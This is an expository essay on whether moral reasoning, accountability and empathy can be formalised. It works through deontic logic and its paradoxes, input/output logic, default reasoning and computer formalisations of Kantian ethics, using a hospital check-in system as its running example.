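# Can empathy, accountability and moral reasoning be formalised in logic or computation?

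## What would it mean to formalise empathy, accountability or moral reasoning?

To formalise something is to state it in a language that has exact rules for forming expressions and drawing conclusions from them. Mathematicians have long done this for arithmetic and geometry. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to do the same for reasoning about what one ought to do, answering for one's acts, and empathising with other people. Some want to understand these abilities better by describing them precisely. Others want to build machines that have them, or at least behave as if they did. People disagree about whether either project can succeed, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing different claims.

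The medical ethicist Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, describes a simple case. A patient who has gone home from hospital receives automated check-ins through an online portal. A conversational system asks about pain, fever and whether the patient is taking the medicines. Depending on the answers, it replies with reassurance, standard advice or a prompt to seek further help.

Much of this conduct is easy to write down as rules. A programmer can list the questions, fix the hours at which they go out, set a threshold (a temperature of 38 °C, say) and attach a message to each range of answers. Other parts are harder. If the patient replies "can't complain", a nurse who knew him might recognise a man who never complains, and telephone him. Wagner lists several things the scripted exchange lacks, including interpreting ambiguity, noticing what a patient leaves unsaid, and being someone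 whom others can hold responsible. Reading an ambiguous reply might take only a very long rule, or a skill that a machine could learn from examples, but being held responsible does not look like a rule for producing messages.

### A formal language in miniature

The fever rule illustrates how a formal language works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the standard definition of a formal language as a set of strings that a few rules generate from a fixed alphabet. Here the alphabet can consist of a name, *a*; a variable, *x*; two predicate letters, *F* and *N*; the signs → ("if … then") and ∀ ("for every"); and brackets. The syntax is the set of rules for combining and transforming these symbols, which apply regardless of what the symbols mean. A clerk who didn't know what the letters stood for could still tell that ∀x(Fx → Nx) obeys the rules and )F→∀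 does not.

Semantics gives the formula a meaning through an interpretation, which picks a domain (the things under discussion), assigns each name to something in the domain, and assigns each predicate letter the set of things it applies to. Suppose the domain is the hospital's discharged patients, *a* is a Mrs Adams, *F* applies to patients with a temperature above 38 °C, and *N* applies to patients whom a nurse ought to telephone. The formula then means that a nurse ought to telephone every feverish patient. But the same symbols can be interpreted without any reference to hospitals. If the domain is the whole numbers, *a* is the number 12, *F* applies to multiples of four, and *N* applies to even numbers, the formula means that every multiple of four is even, which is a truth of arithmetic.

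A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is either a premise or the result of applying a stated rule to earlier lines:

1. ∀x(Fx → Nx) (premise)
2. Fa (premise)
3. Fa → Na (from line 1, putting the name *a* for the variable)
4. Na (from lines 2 and 3, by modus ponens: from "if P then Q" and "P", infer "Q")

Under different interpretations of their symbols, these four lines prove that a nurse ought to telephone Mrs Adams and that 12 is even. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, the logician Alfred Tarski held that one of the features of logical consequence is that it depends on the form of the sentences involved. An argument is valid when no interpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The reverse argument, from line 1 and Na to Fa, is invalid because 6 is even but not a multiple of four. In classical logic, every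 argument that can be proved is valid, which logicians call soundness, and every valid argument has a proof, which they call completeness.

A proof does not show that its premises are true. If nurses do not need to telephone patients who run a mild fever after a routine vaccination, line 1 is false, but the proof is still valid. A less obvious problem is that the word "ought" is part of what the letter *N* stands for, so the rules of classical logic cannot be applied to it separately. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, gives "ought" its own symbol.

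An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or machine can follow step by step without using judgement, and a program is an algorithm in a form that a computer can run. A logic determines which sentences follow from the premises. There are endlessly many, most of them useless, and the logic doesn't specify which to derive or when to stop. A program specifies which steps to carry out and in what order. For example, it might read a patient's temperature and compare it with 38°C. If the temperature is higher, the program adds the patient to the nurse's list; otherwise it sends a reassuring message. It then waits until the next day.

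The "otherwise" adds a principle that nobody wrote down. Suppose another patient reports 37.2 °C. The premise that a nurse ought to telephone every feverish patient implies nothing about a patient without a fever, but the program still has to do something, so it tells him that all is well. That reassurance assumes that a patient without a fever does not need a call, which is probably false. A designer can therefore state sound principles and build a system whose behaviour goes beyond them, so anyone who wants to know what the system will do has to read the program as well as the principles.

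### The three competences and their parts

Moral reasoning goes from facts and principles to a verdict with reasons. Suppose Mrs Adams tells the check-in system that she has stopped taking her tablets, and asks it not to tell her doctor. One principle favours keeping her confidence, another favours preventing serious harm, and the facts (which tablets they are, how dangerous it is to stop them) bear on which should give way. A verdict without reasons would not show much competence, because a coin toss could also produce one. James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), thinks it more credible to test a machine by asking for its justifications and judging those than by comparing its decisions with human ones, because people often disagree about ethics. Establishing the facts also takes more than measurement, since even an agent that follows only the principle "do no harm" has to know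 what counts as harm, as Stenseke observes in *How to build nice robots* (2025).

Accountability has a causal part and an answerability part. Suppose the system sends a reassuring message to a patient who is developing an infection, and he ends up in intensive care. The causal question is whether the message brought this about, which depends on whether he would have sought treatment sooner without it. Answerability concerns who must explain and justify what happened when asked. It might be the hospital, the company that sold the software, or the clinician who approved the threshold. Either part can occur without the other. A storm can cause damage without being answerable for it, while a minister may have to answer for a blunder that she neither made nor could have prevented. Moor accepts this distinction for machines, suggesting that people could hold a robot causally responsible for what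 it does and then repair it. That leaves open who owes the patient's family an explanation.

*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) divides empathy further, into three dimensions that psychologists commonly recognise. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person believes, wants and feels. Affective empathy is sharing another person's feeling while knowing that it is theirs and not one's own. Empathic concern is caring about the other person's welfare and being moved to help. A skilled swindler can have cognitive empathy without empathic concern. Rubin and colleagues expect AI to do well at recognising emotional states, but deny that it shares feelings or cares, at least in its present form. Their paper is largely theoretical, and they call for experiments.

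Writers can seem to disagree about empathy only because they define it differently. Moor proposes giving robots a theory of human needs, with a list of behavioural signs to watch for, so that they might understand people through inference "although not through empathy". Under Rubin and colleagues' definitions, that kind of inference would be cognitive empathy.

The miniature language above would not be enough to formalise cognitive empathy. Mrs Adams is afraid of warfarin. Her new tablets are warfarin, but she does not recognise the brand name. It does not follow that she is afraid of her new tablets. Classical logic allows one to swap two names for the same thing wherever they occur, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry assumes a language in which this swap never fails. The swap often fails in reports of what people believe and fear, so a formal account of those reports needs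 additional formal tools.

### Describing, performing, possessing

The claim that a moral competence "can be formalised" may mean any of three things. It may mean that the competence has a formal description, which states exactly what it consists in. It may mean that a system can perform as if it had the competence, asking and answering questions as a good reasoner or a sympathetic nurse would. Or it may mean that the system has the competence, so that it really does reason morally, answer for its actions or empathise.

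A task can have an exact definition that no one can carry out in practice. Perfect play in chess is defined by working backwards from checkmate through every possible reply, but no computer can search enough positions to play that way from the opening move. People can also perform tasks they cannot describe. Children speak grammatically years before they can state a rule of grammar, and most never can. Moor defends ethical machines on similar grounds. Even if no algorithm settles every moral question, people still manage to act ethically by some procedure, and he sees no reason why a robot could not have an equivalent one.

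It therefore matters whether an objection is to describing a capacity, performing it or possessing it. If no finite list of principles can capture morality, that is a problem for descriptions that rely on such a list, but a system that learned from examples might still perform well. If a moral calculation would take longer than the age of the universe, a machine could not perform it in practice, but the description may still be correct. If a machine feels nothing, that is a reason to deny that it has affective empathy, but not an objection to a psychologist's formal account of affective empathy. The philosopher John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols does not amount to understanding them also concerns possession. So does Wagner's complaint that a check-in system cannot be the answerable party, though he grants that it can mimic the cadence of a human follow-up.

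A claim that a formal language describes reasoning can be more or less ambitious. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several views of how a formal language relates to ordinary speech. On one view, the formulas show the real structure underlying correct reasoning. On another, they are a mathematical model, like the Bohr model of the atom, which simplifies some features and ignores others to clarify the rest. If a logic of obligation leaves out, for example, the tone in which someone breaks bad news, that omission counts against the more ambitious first view but not the second, because a model is supposed to leave things out.

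The three claims are separable, but they may coincide for some competences. Moor points out that a chess program plays well without consciousness, and he thinks that in ethics too the crucial thing is to receive the necessary information and process it acceptably. This is plausible for chess, because playing well is just making good moves. Moral reasoning may or may not be like chess in this respect, but affective empathy seems not to be, because its definition includes a shared feeling.

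### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Moor also introduced, in 2006, the classification that most writers on the subject start from. It sorts machines by the role ethics plays in what they do.

Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Examples are a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the demand for child riders. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Examples are a cash machine that must pay out the right sum and an aircraft alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Explicit ethical agents can identify ethically relevant information in a range of situations, work out what to do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Moor describes them as acting from ethics and not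 merely according to it. Full ethical agents make such judgements and also have consciousness, intentionality (their states are about things in the world) and free will. Moor's example is a normal adult human.

The check-in system is clearly an ethical impact agent, and its fever threshold also makes it an implicit ethical agent. It would become an explicit one only if it could respond sensibly to Mrs Adams's request for secrecy. Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents because full agents might never exist and implicit agents were too modest a goal.

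*Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) describes an explicit agent as one that has general principles "or at least act[s] as if it had" them, and suggests that the difference from an implicit agent may be a matter of degree. Calling a machine an explicit ethical agent therefore does not specify whether it has principles or only acts as if it did. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) argues that the weaker kinds of "ethical agent" are not agents at all. If this is right, "agent" is the wrong word for a cash machine, but the design differences Moor identified would remain.

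### From Leibniz to language models

People hoped to reach agreement by calculation long before there were computers. In the seventeenth century Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined an exact artificial language in which two people who disagreed could sit down and say "let us calculate". In 1789 Jeremy Bentham proposed something closer to a moral sum. The reasoner would score each pleasure and pain that an act produces for its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, allow for the further pleasures and pains it is likely to bring, and add up the results for everyone affected. Bentham did not expect anyone to go through the whole procedure before every judgement. Modern deontic logic dates from a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright.

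Machine ethics, the attempt to build artificial moral agents (machines that make, or are said to make, moral decisions), became a research field in the 2000s. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, conceded that computing people's ethical beliefs "might seem impossible" but thought it essential to try, partly to avert harm from increasingly autonomous machines and partly to benefit ethics itself. Stenseke explains that ethics could benefit because anyone who programs a piece of morality has to understand it well enough to state it as an algorithm. In 2009 Moor still thought that hand-written scripts were perhaps the best way to give a machine ethical knowledge, and mentioned training a neural network as an alternative. Today's language models are neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text to produce more of it. Given the case of Mrs Adams and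 her tablets, such a model will produce an answer that weighs confidentiality against harm and gives reasons, although no programmer wrote a rule for her case.

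## Can obligations be written in a logic?

Suppose a ward sister tells a nurse, "Phone every patient with a fever." Mrs Adams has a fever, so the nurse concludes that he has to phone her. The inference looks valid, but validity depends on truth, and the sister's order is neither true nor false. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised this problem in the 1930s. If logic relates only sentences that are true or false, there can be no logic of commands, yet people infer one command from another all the time.

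The usual reply distinguishes a norm from a statement about a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the example "You may park here for one hour". An official who says this may be granting permission, while a passer-by who says it is reporting a rule, and her report may be false. On this view, deontic logic is about reports like hers, which are true or false. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call this the mainstream approach and mention a rival attempt to build a logic of imperatives directly.

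The reply does not explain how a set of norms can require things that it does not mention. Suppose one hospital rule requires the nurse to telephone Mrs Adams, and another requires him to write a note. Do the rules require him to do both? A report like the passer-by's is true or false only if that question already has an answer.

### Standard deontic logic

The best-known system, standard deontic logic, treats "it ought to be that the nurse telephones" as an ordinary true-or-false sentence despite this difficulty. It adds one symbol, O, to the logic of "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). O goes in front of a whole sentence. If *p* means that the nurse telephones Mrs Adams, O*p* means that it ought to be that he does. An act is forbidden if its omission is obligatory (O¬*p*), and permitted if it is not forbidden (¬O¬*p*). The arrow means less than "if … then" usually does,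 since *p* → *q* is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false.

The system consists of three kinds of axiom and two rules:

- Every tautology, such as *p* ∨ ¬*p*, is an axiom.
- Axiom K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and it ought to be that *p*, then it ought to be that *q*.
- Axiom D: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Modus ponens, as in classical logic.
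- Necessitation: if *p* is a theorem, so is O*p*.

The rule of necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, so it is obligatory that either it rains or it does not, which is odd. One can object that nothing was obligatory before there were rational agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few logicians defend the rule as a truth about duty. They keep it because it places the system in a family of logics that they understand well.

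The semantics uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Some worlds are ideal relative to a given world, meaning that everything obligatory in the given world is done in them. O*p* is true in a world if *p* is true in all the worlds that are ideal relative to it, and *p* is permitted if it is true in at least one of them. Every world must have at least one ideal world. This makes axiom D valid, because if O*p* and O¬*p* were both true, *p* would have to be both true and false in that ideal world. People break their obligations, so the actual world need not be ideal and O*p* does not imply *p*.

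Suppose that the nurse ought to telephone Mrs Adams (*p*) and record the call (*q*). It should follow that he ought to telephone her, and it does:

1. (*p* ∧ *q*) → *p* (tautology)
2. O((*p* ∧ *q*) → *p*) (line 1, necessitation)
3. O((*p* ∧ *q*) → *p*) → (O(*p* ∧ *q*) → O*p*) (axiom K)
4. O(*p* ∧ *q*) → O*p* (lines 2 and 3, modus ponens)

The same steps work whenever one sentence logically implies another, so whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. Logicians call this principle inheritance.

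### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a short example that standard deontic logic cannot handle. It has four premises:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

All four could easily be true together, and none of them seems to follow from the others. The third is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which specifies what someone ought to do if he fails to do what he should. Such obligations are common: people who break promises ought to apologise, and borrowers who return books late have to pay a fine. A logic that could not express them could not be used to work out what people should do after they have done wrong.

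Let *g* mean that Jones goes and *t* that he tells them. If the symbols follow the English word order, the premises lead to a contradiction:

1. O*g* (premise)
2. O(*g* → *t*) (premise)
3. ¬*g* → O¬*t* (premise)
4. ¬*g* (premise)
5. O*g* → O*t* (line 2, axiom K, modus ponens)
6. O*t* (lines 1 and 5, modus ponens)
7. O¬*t* (lines 3 and 4, modus ponens)
8. ¬O¬*t* (line 6, axiom D, modus ponens)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. The translation may be at fault, since it puts O outside the conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3. Moving O outside in both lines turns the third premise into O(¬*g* → ¬*t*). This removes the contradiction, but now the third premise follows from the first. If *g* is true, ¬*g* → ¬*t* is true because its "if" part is false, so by inheritance O*g* implies O(¬*g* → ¬*t*). For the same reason, O*g* implies that it ought to be that if Jones does not go, he burns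 their house down, so the new translation fails to capture what people mean by the third premise.

Moving O inside both conditionals turns the second premise into *g* → O*t*, which follows from the fourth premise, again because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. Changing both premises at once makes both redundant. No arrangement of O and the arrow keeps the four sentences consistent and independent of one another.

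Another quick fix is to drop axiom D, which some philosophers reject anyway because they believe in real moral dilemmas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives several reasons why this does not help. Jones still ends up with an obligation to tell and an obligation not to, although nothing in the story suggests a dilemma. Worse, K and necessitation turn any such pair into an obligation to do everything. The remaining axioms also let one combine separate obligations. If you ought to keep your promise and you ought to apologise for not keeping it, it follows that you ought to both keep it and apologise for not keeping it.

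### Ross's letter and the gentle murderer

Two other well-known paradoxes depend on inheritance. Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, published the older one in 1941. If you ought to post a letter, then you also ought to post it or burn it, because "you post it" implies "you post it or burn it". Someone who burns the letter could then claim to have met one of his obligations.

James Forrester's 1984 paradox combines inheritance with a contrary-to-duty obligation. Doe ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her, so he ought to kill her gently. Killing gently is a way of killing, so by inheritance he ought to kill her, which contradicts the obligation not to kill her.

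Defenders of inheritance think that Ross's example rests on a confusion. The obligation to post the letter is still in force, so a person who burns it has done wrong, even though he has satisfied the obligation to post it or burn it. "You ought to post it or burn it" sounds strange only because a speaker who knew that the letter ought to be posted would have said so. This is a good defence, since many true sentences are odd things to say. But it explains only why a sentence sounds odd, so it does not help with Forrester's example, where the premises lead to a contradiction.

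Giving up inheritance blocks both paradoxes. But if the nurse ought to telephone and record the call, it would no longer follow that the nurse ought to telephone. A logician who gives up inheritance has to find a weaker principle that allows the good inferences and excludes the bad ones.

### Ranking worlds from best to worst

Many logicians concluded from Chisholm's example that conditional obligation needs its own symbol, O(*q* | *p*), which means that *q* ought to be the case given *p*. Bengt Hansson proposed a semantics for it in 1969. He ranked worlds from best to worst instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal. O(*q* | *p*) is true if *q* is true in all the best of the worlds where *p* is true. An unconditional obligation holds in all the best worlds overall.

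For Jones, the worlds might rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and does not tell them he is coming.
4. He stays at home after telling them he is coming.

He goes in the best world overall, so the first premise is true. He tells them in the better of the two worlds where he goes, so O(*t* | *g*) is true. He keeps quiet in the better of the two worlds where he stays at home, so O(¬*t* | ¬*g*) is true. The actual world is one of the bottom two, so the fourth premise is true. The four premises are therefore consistent. They are also independent. For example, swapping the last two worlds makes only the third premise false.

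Hansson's semantics implies that Jones ought to tell them even though he is not going, because he tells them in the best world overall. It does not allow factual detachment, the inference of O¬*t* from O(¬*t* | ¬*g*) and the fact that he stays at home. It has deontic detachment, the inference of O*t* from O(*t* | *g*) and the obligation O*g*. Allowing both without restriction would bring back Chisholm's contradiction.

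Without factual detachment, it is hard to see the point of a conditional obligation, since someone who learns that its condition is true still cannot infer what to do. But accepting factual detachment means that Forrester's murderer is obliged to kill gently merely because he is going to kill, although he could still refrain. Loewer and Belzer conclude in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that each of the two proposed kinds of conditional-obligation operator captures only part of what "ought" means.

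A popular compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled. While Jones can still catch a train, he ought to go and to tell his neighbours he is coming. Once the last train has left, he stays at home in every world that remains open, and in the best of those worlds he doesn't tell them he is coming. This seems right, but it depends on what counts as settled. José Carmo and Andrew Jones (2002) distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones, which depend on what is fixed given the agent's decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a man could then escape an actual obligation by deciding not to fulfil it, even though he could still change his mind.

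Carmo and Jones's logic is one of the most elaborate repairs. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) encoded a version of it in a computer proof assistant in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*. Kjos-Hanssen (2020) showed in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones for contrary-to-duty* that one of Carmo and Jones's conditions on their models conflicts with the others, and proposed a way to remove the conflict.

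### Norms without truth values

Input/output logic starts from Jørgensen's dilemma and accepts that norms are neither true nor false. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced it in 2000. *What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2007) explains that the system treats a norm as a pair (*a*, *x*) rather than a formula, where *a* is a situation and *x* is what the norm requires in it. A code is a set of such pairs. Logic serves only as a "secretarial assistant", which prepares the facts that go into the code and unpacks the requirements that come out.

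Chisholm's norms become the pairs (⊤, *g*), (*g*, *t*) and (¬*g*, ¬*t*). The symbol ⊤ stands for a logical truth, so the first norm applies in every situation. To find out what Jones ought to do, one takes the facts and everything that follows from them, collects the requirements of all the norms that apply, and derives what follows from those requirements. One version of the system then treats these requirements as further inputs, which may make more norms apply. Before anyone knows what Jones will do, this version requires *g*. That triggers the second norm, which requires *t*, so Jones ought to go and tell them.

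If we add the fact that Jones does not go, the contradiction returns. The first norm still requires *g*, which triggers the second and yields *t*, while the third yields ¬*t*. To avoid this, Makinson and van der Torre apply only the largest subsets of the code whose output is consistent with the facts. No such subset can contain the first norm, because that norm requires Jones to go and he does not. Without it, the second norm no longer applies, and the third yields ¬*t*, so Jones ought not to tell them he is coming.

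Most people would give Jones this advice, and it comes from a system that doesn't treat norms as true. But the final output leaves out the requirement to go, so one has to look back at the whole code of norms to see that he has done wrong.

Makinson and van der Torre acknowledge other weaknesses. They take an example from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot in which a holiday cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but must have both a fence and a warning sign if it does have a dog. If there is a dog and the ban is written as one norm, the constrained system requires a fence and a sign. If the ban is split into "no fence" and "no dog", the system produces two rival outputs, one with a fence and a sign and one with no fence. A lawyer would not expect an owner's duties to depend on whether the drafter used one sentence or two. Makinson and van der Torre remark that solving this by automatically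 splitting every norm "looks suspiciously like hacking".

Treating norms as pairs also makes them hard to combine with other statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear how to express a claim such as "people believe that murder is wrong, and sometimes commit it", or the claim that it is permissible for something to be obligatory. Ross's paradox also remains, because one of the system's rules allows any output to be weakened, so an obligation to post the letter yields an obligation to post it or burn it. Hansson's semantics has the same feature, because if Jones posts the letter in all the best worlds, then he posts it or burns it in all of them.

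### Reasons that give way

None of this deals with conflicts between duties. Mrs Adams's request for secrecy about her tablets sets a duty to keep her confidence against a duty to prevent serious harm. In standard deontic logic these are O¬*d* and O*d*, where *d* means that the system tells the doctor, and axiom D makes them contradictory. Since a contradiction implies every statement, it would follow that the system is obliged to do everything. Hospital staff face such conflicts every week without drawing that conclusion.

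The philosopher John Horty, in his book *Reasons as Defaults*, treats a reason as a default rule, which supports a conclusion unless something overrides it. Two defaults are enough for a simple version of Mrs Adams's case:

- If a patient asks for secrecy, do not tell the doctor.
- If silence puts a patient in serious danger, tell the doctor.

A priority ordering ranks the second default above the first. A default is triggered if its "if" part holds, and defeated if a triggered default of higher priority supports the opposite conclusion. Mrs Adams has asked for secrecy and her tablets are warfarin, which is dangerous to stop without advice, so both defaults are triggered. The second defeats the first, so the system ought to tell the doctor. If the tablets turn out to be vitamins, the second default is not triggered and her request for secrecy stands.

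Without a priority ordering, there are two acceptable ways to apply the defaults, one that ends in telling and one that ends in silence. Horty considers two ways to interpret such a tie. In the first, each conclusion is a real obligation, so the system faces a dilemma. In the second, only what both conclusions have in common is obligatory, so the system ought to tell or not tell, which doesn't help it decide. The choice depends on whether one believes in moral dilemmas, but either interpretation can be written precisely in logic.

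Under this approach, a new premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. Someone who knows only that Mrs Adams asked for secrecy should conclude that the doctor ought not to be told, but should withdraw that conclusion on learning about the warfarin. Lawyers and doctors constantly reason like this, and Horty's account also serves as a reply to philosophers who deny that morality involves general principles. In 2013, however, Broersen and colleagues listed as an open question whether tools developed for this kind of reasoning suit obligations and permissions.

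Applying the simplest form of the approach to Jones gives one reason for doubt. The default "go" conflicts with the known fact that he does not go, so it drops out, and the default "if you do not go, do not tell them" takes effect. The advice about telling is correct. But if Jones had stayed at home because his own child was choking, his duty to the neighbours would have given way to something more important. In Chisholm's story nothing outweighed the duty and he simply failed to do it, so he has more to apologise for. Horty's definitions do distinguish a default that a stronger one defeats from a default that conflicts with the facts, but "Jones ought to go" disappears from the conclusions in both cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar concern that a related proposal by Daniel Bonevac may not distinguish a violated obligation from a defeated one.

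### Do the paradoxes tell against formalisation itself?

Chisholm's paradox refutes standard deontic logic as an account of how people reason about obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports nearly universal agreement that the system cannot represent Chisholm's third premise, and Broersen and colleagues call its name a misnomer because nobody treats it as the standard any more. The picture of ideal worlds also has trouble when no duty is broken. Horty imagines an agent who can either keep $5 or gamble it, in which case he may win another $5 or lose what he has. He gambles in all the best worlds, since those are the ones in which he wins. But it does not follow that he ought to gamble, because what happens in the best outcome can be a poor guide to what a person should choose.

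A sceptic might argue more broadly that if duty had a logical form, someone would have found it by now. Logicians have worked on Chisholm's four sentences for more than sixty years. They have tried extra operators, new conditionals, pairs, rankings and defaults, but each repair has drawbacks. New repairs still appear. *Two dimensional Standard Deontic Logic*, for example, presents a system meant to overcome the Chisholm, Ross and Forrester paradoxes together, and remarks that logicians could have had it in the 1970s.

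This argument assumes that all the repairs aim at the same thing, which Thomason and a colleague at the University of Michigan deny. They agree that no definitive solution has emerged, but think this is because the paradox combines several problems, including how to formalise conditional "oughts" and how the meaning of an unconditional "ought" depends on context. Jones's case supports them. "You ought to go, and to let them know you're coming" is good advice while he can still go, but once he cannot, "Don't tell them you're coming" is good advice. Hansson's semantics gives an exact account of the first, and constrained input/output logic gives one of the second. The English word "ought" covers both, and people only noticed how much they were relying on context when they tried to formalise the sentences. So the failure to find one logic of obligation is some evidence that "ought" has no single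 logic, but much weaker evidence that its separate meanings cannot each have one.

A better argument for the sceptic is that the repairs rely on judgements made outside the logic. Someone has to supply Hansson's ranking of worlds, decide when Jones's absence is settled, choose the wording of the cottage rules and put Mrs Adams's safety above her secret. Even the translation from English can depend on a prior judgement about what should follow. Carmo and Jones require that each sentence be translated independently of the others, so that nobody can pick a translation just because it avoids trouble. Yet in discussing a repair that uses counterfactual conditionals ("if he were to go, then …"), the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers defending one reading of a premise on the ground that the more natural reading makes the set of premises inconsistent.

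A formal description of moral reasoning would therefore have to include rankings and priorities as well as rules of inference. Deontic logic can state exactly what follows from those rankings, but it has no axiom that ranks Mrs Adams's safety above her privacy, nor would we expect one.

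## Can a moral theory be turned into a program?

Users of deontic logic must supply the rankings and priorities themselves, but a moral theory might provide them. Kant, for example, proposed a test for the principles people act on, and utilitarians propose adding up benefits and harms. If a programmer could encode such a theory, a computer might reach moral verdicts without anyone ranking duties case by case.

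Researchers have tried to turn most of the main moral theories into programs. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) describes a survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues that sorts these systems by ethical theory, overall design and technical details such as the choice of logic. Singh also distinguishes top-down systems, whose programmers start from a theory, from bottom-up systems, which learn from earlier moral judgements.

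### Kant and the false promise

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) uses the example of Karli, who wants to travel but has no money. She is thinking of borrowing some from her friend Jan and falsely promising to repay it. Kant's Formula of Universal Law allows her to act only on a maxim (her principle of action) that she could at the same time will as a law for everyone. She has to ask whether she can imagine, without contradiction, a world in which everyone acts on her maxim. Olson points out that her own preferences don't matter here.

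Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant meant. On the logical interpretation, Karli's maxim fails because promising could not exist in a world where everyone promised falsely. Violence is harder to condemn on this interpretation. If a mother kills her crying children to get some sleep, killing would still be possible however many mothers did the same, because it does not depend on any convention. Christine Korsgaard defends the practical interpretation, on which a maxim is wrong if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on it. Singh and Olson both formalise this interpretation.

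The idea of a Kantian machine is older than either attempt. According to Singh, the philosopher Thomas Powers argued in 2006 that Kant's ethics was a good candidate for programming because computers handle formal rules well. He also expected difficulties, including defining Kant's principle exactly and automating a logic in which new information can overturn a conclusion.

Singh represents a maxim as a circumstance *C*, an act *A* and a goal *G*: "in circumstances *C*, do *A* for the sake of *G*". Four definitions lead to a verdict:

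- I will the maxim if I do *A* in every world where *C* holds.
- The maxim is effective for me if, in every world, *G* comes about exactly when I will the maxim.
- The maxim is not universalisable if it stops being effective for me when everyone wills it.
- A maxim is well-formed if *C* does not already imply *A* or *G*.

The Formula of Universal Law then becomes an axiom: if a well-formed maxim is not universalisable, it is prohibited. Singh added this axiom to an existing version of Carmo and Jones's logic in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks proofs and can search for them. The additions came to about 100 lines of code. The false promise goes through the definitions like this:

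1. *C* is "I am short of cash", *A* is "I falsely promise to repay a loan", and *G* is "I get some money". (input)
2. If everyone wills this maxim, everyone who is short of cash makes false promises. (definition of willing)
3. If everyone who is short of cash makes false promises, lenders stop believing them and stop lending. (premise about human behaviour)
4. So if everyone wills the maxim and I am short of cash, I make the promise but get no money. (lines 2 and 3)
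5. So the maxim is not universalisable. (line 4 and the definitions)
6. So it is prohibited. (line 5 and the axiom)

Singh discusses the false promise only informally. The proof checked in Isabelle has the same structure but is about lying. Its premise about human behaviour is that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody believes it. Singh defines a lie as a deliberate falsehood whose goal requires someone to believe it. A joke may use the same falsehood, but its goal does not require anyone to believe it, and Singh uses Isabelle to prove that joking is permissible.

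Another of Singh's examples is less convincing. A murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. Korsgaard argues that you may lie, because he is hiding his own intentions and so your maxim is to lie to a liar. Singh adds premises about what the murderer believes, and Isabelle proves that the lie is permissible. But according to a comment in the code, the proof does not use Korsgaard's common-sense premises, which are too weak to generate a prohibition. The proof therefore reaches Korsgaard's verdict without checking her argument for it.

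Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a formalisation behaves as Kantian ethics should, for instance by never producing contradictory obligations. Singh's system passes all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two, and the underlying logic alone passes none. Singh used the tests while developing the system, so its perfect score is only weak evidence about how it would handle new cases.

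Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, would leave the premise about human behaviour to observation. They consider a shoplifter with two reasons for stealing: she wants an item on display, and she can get away with taking it. If *C* stands for her reasons and *A* for the theft, her plan passes their generalisation test only if this is true:

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

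The formula means that the agent *a* can rationally believe (◇ₐ) that three things are physically possible (P) together: everyone treats those reasons as justifying theft, the reasons still apply to her, and she steals. She cannot rationally believe this, because shops would install better security and she could no longer get away with it. Kim and colleagues use logical notation to derive a "test proposition" from the ethical principle, and propose checking whether it is true, for example by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. They do not supply a proof system or a working program.

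### Gewirth's argument for rights

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from premises that were not moral. His Principle of Generic Consistency holds that everyone who acts for purposes has a right to freedom and well-being. The argument is in the first person:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
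4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. Every agent can reason in the same way, so every agent has this right.

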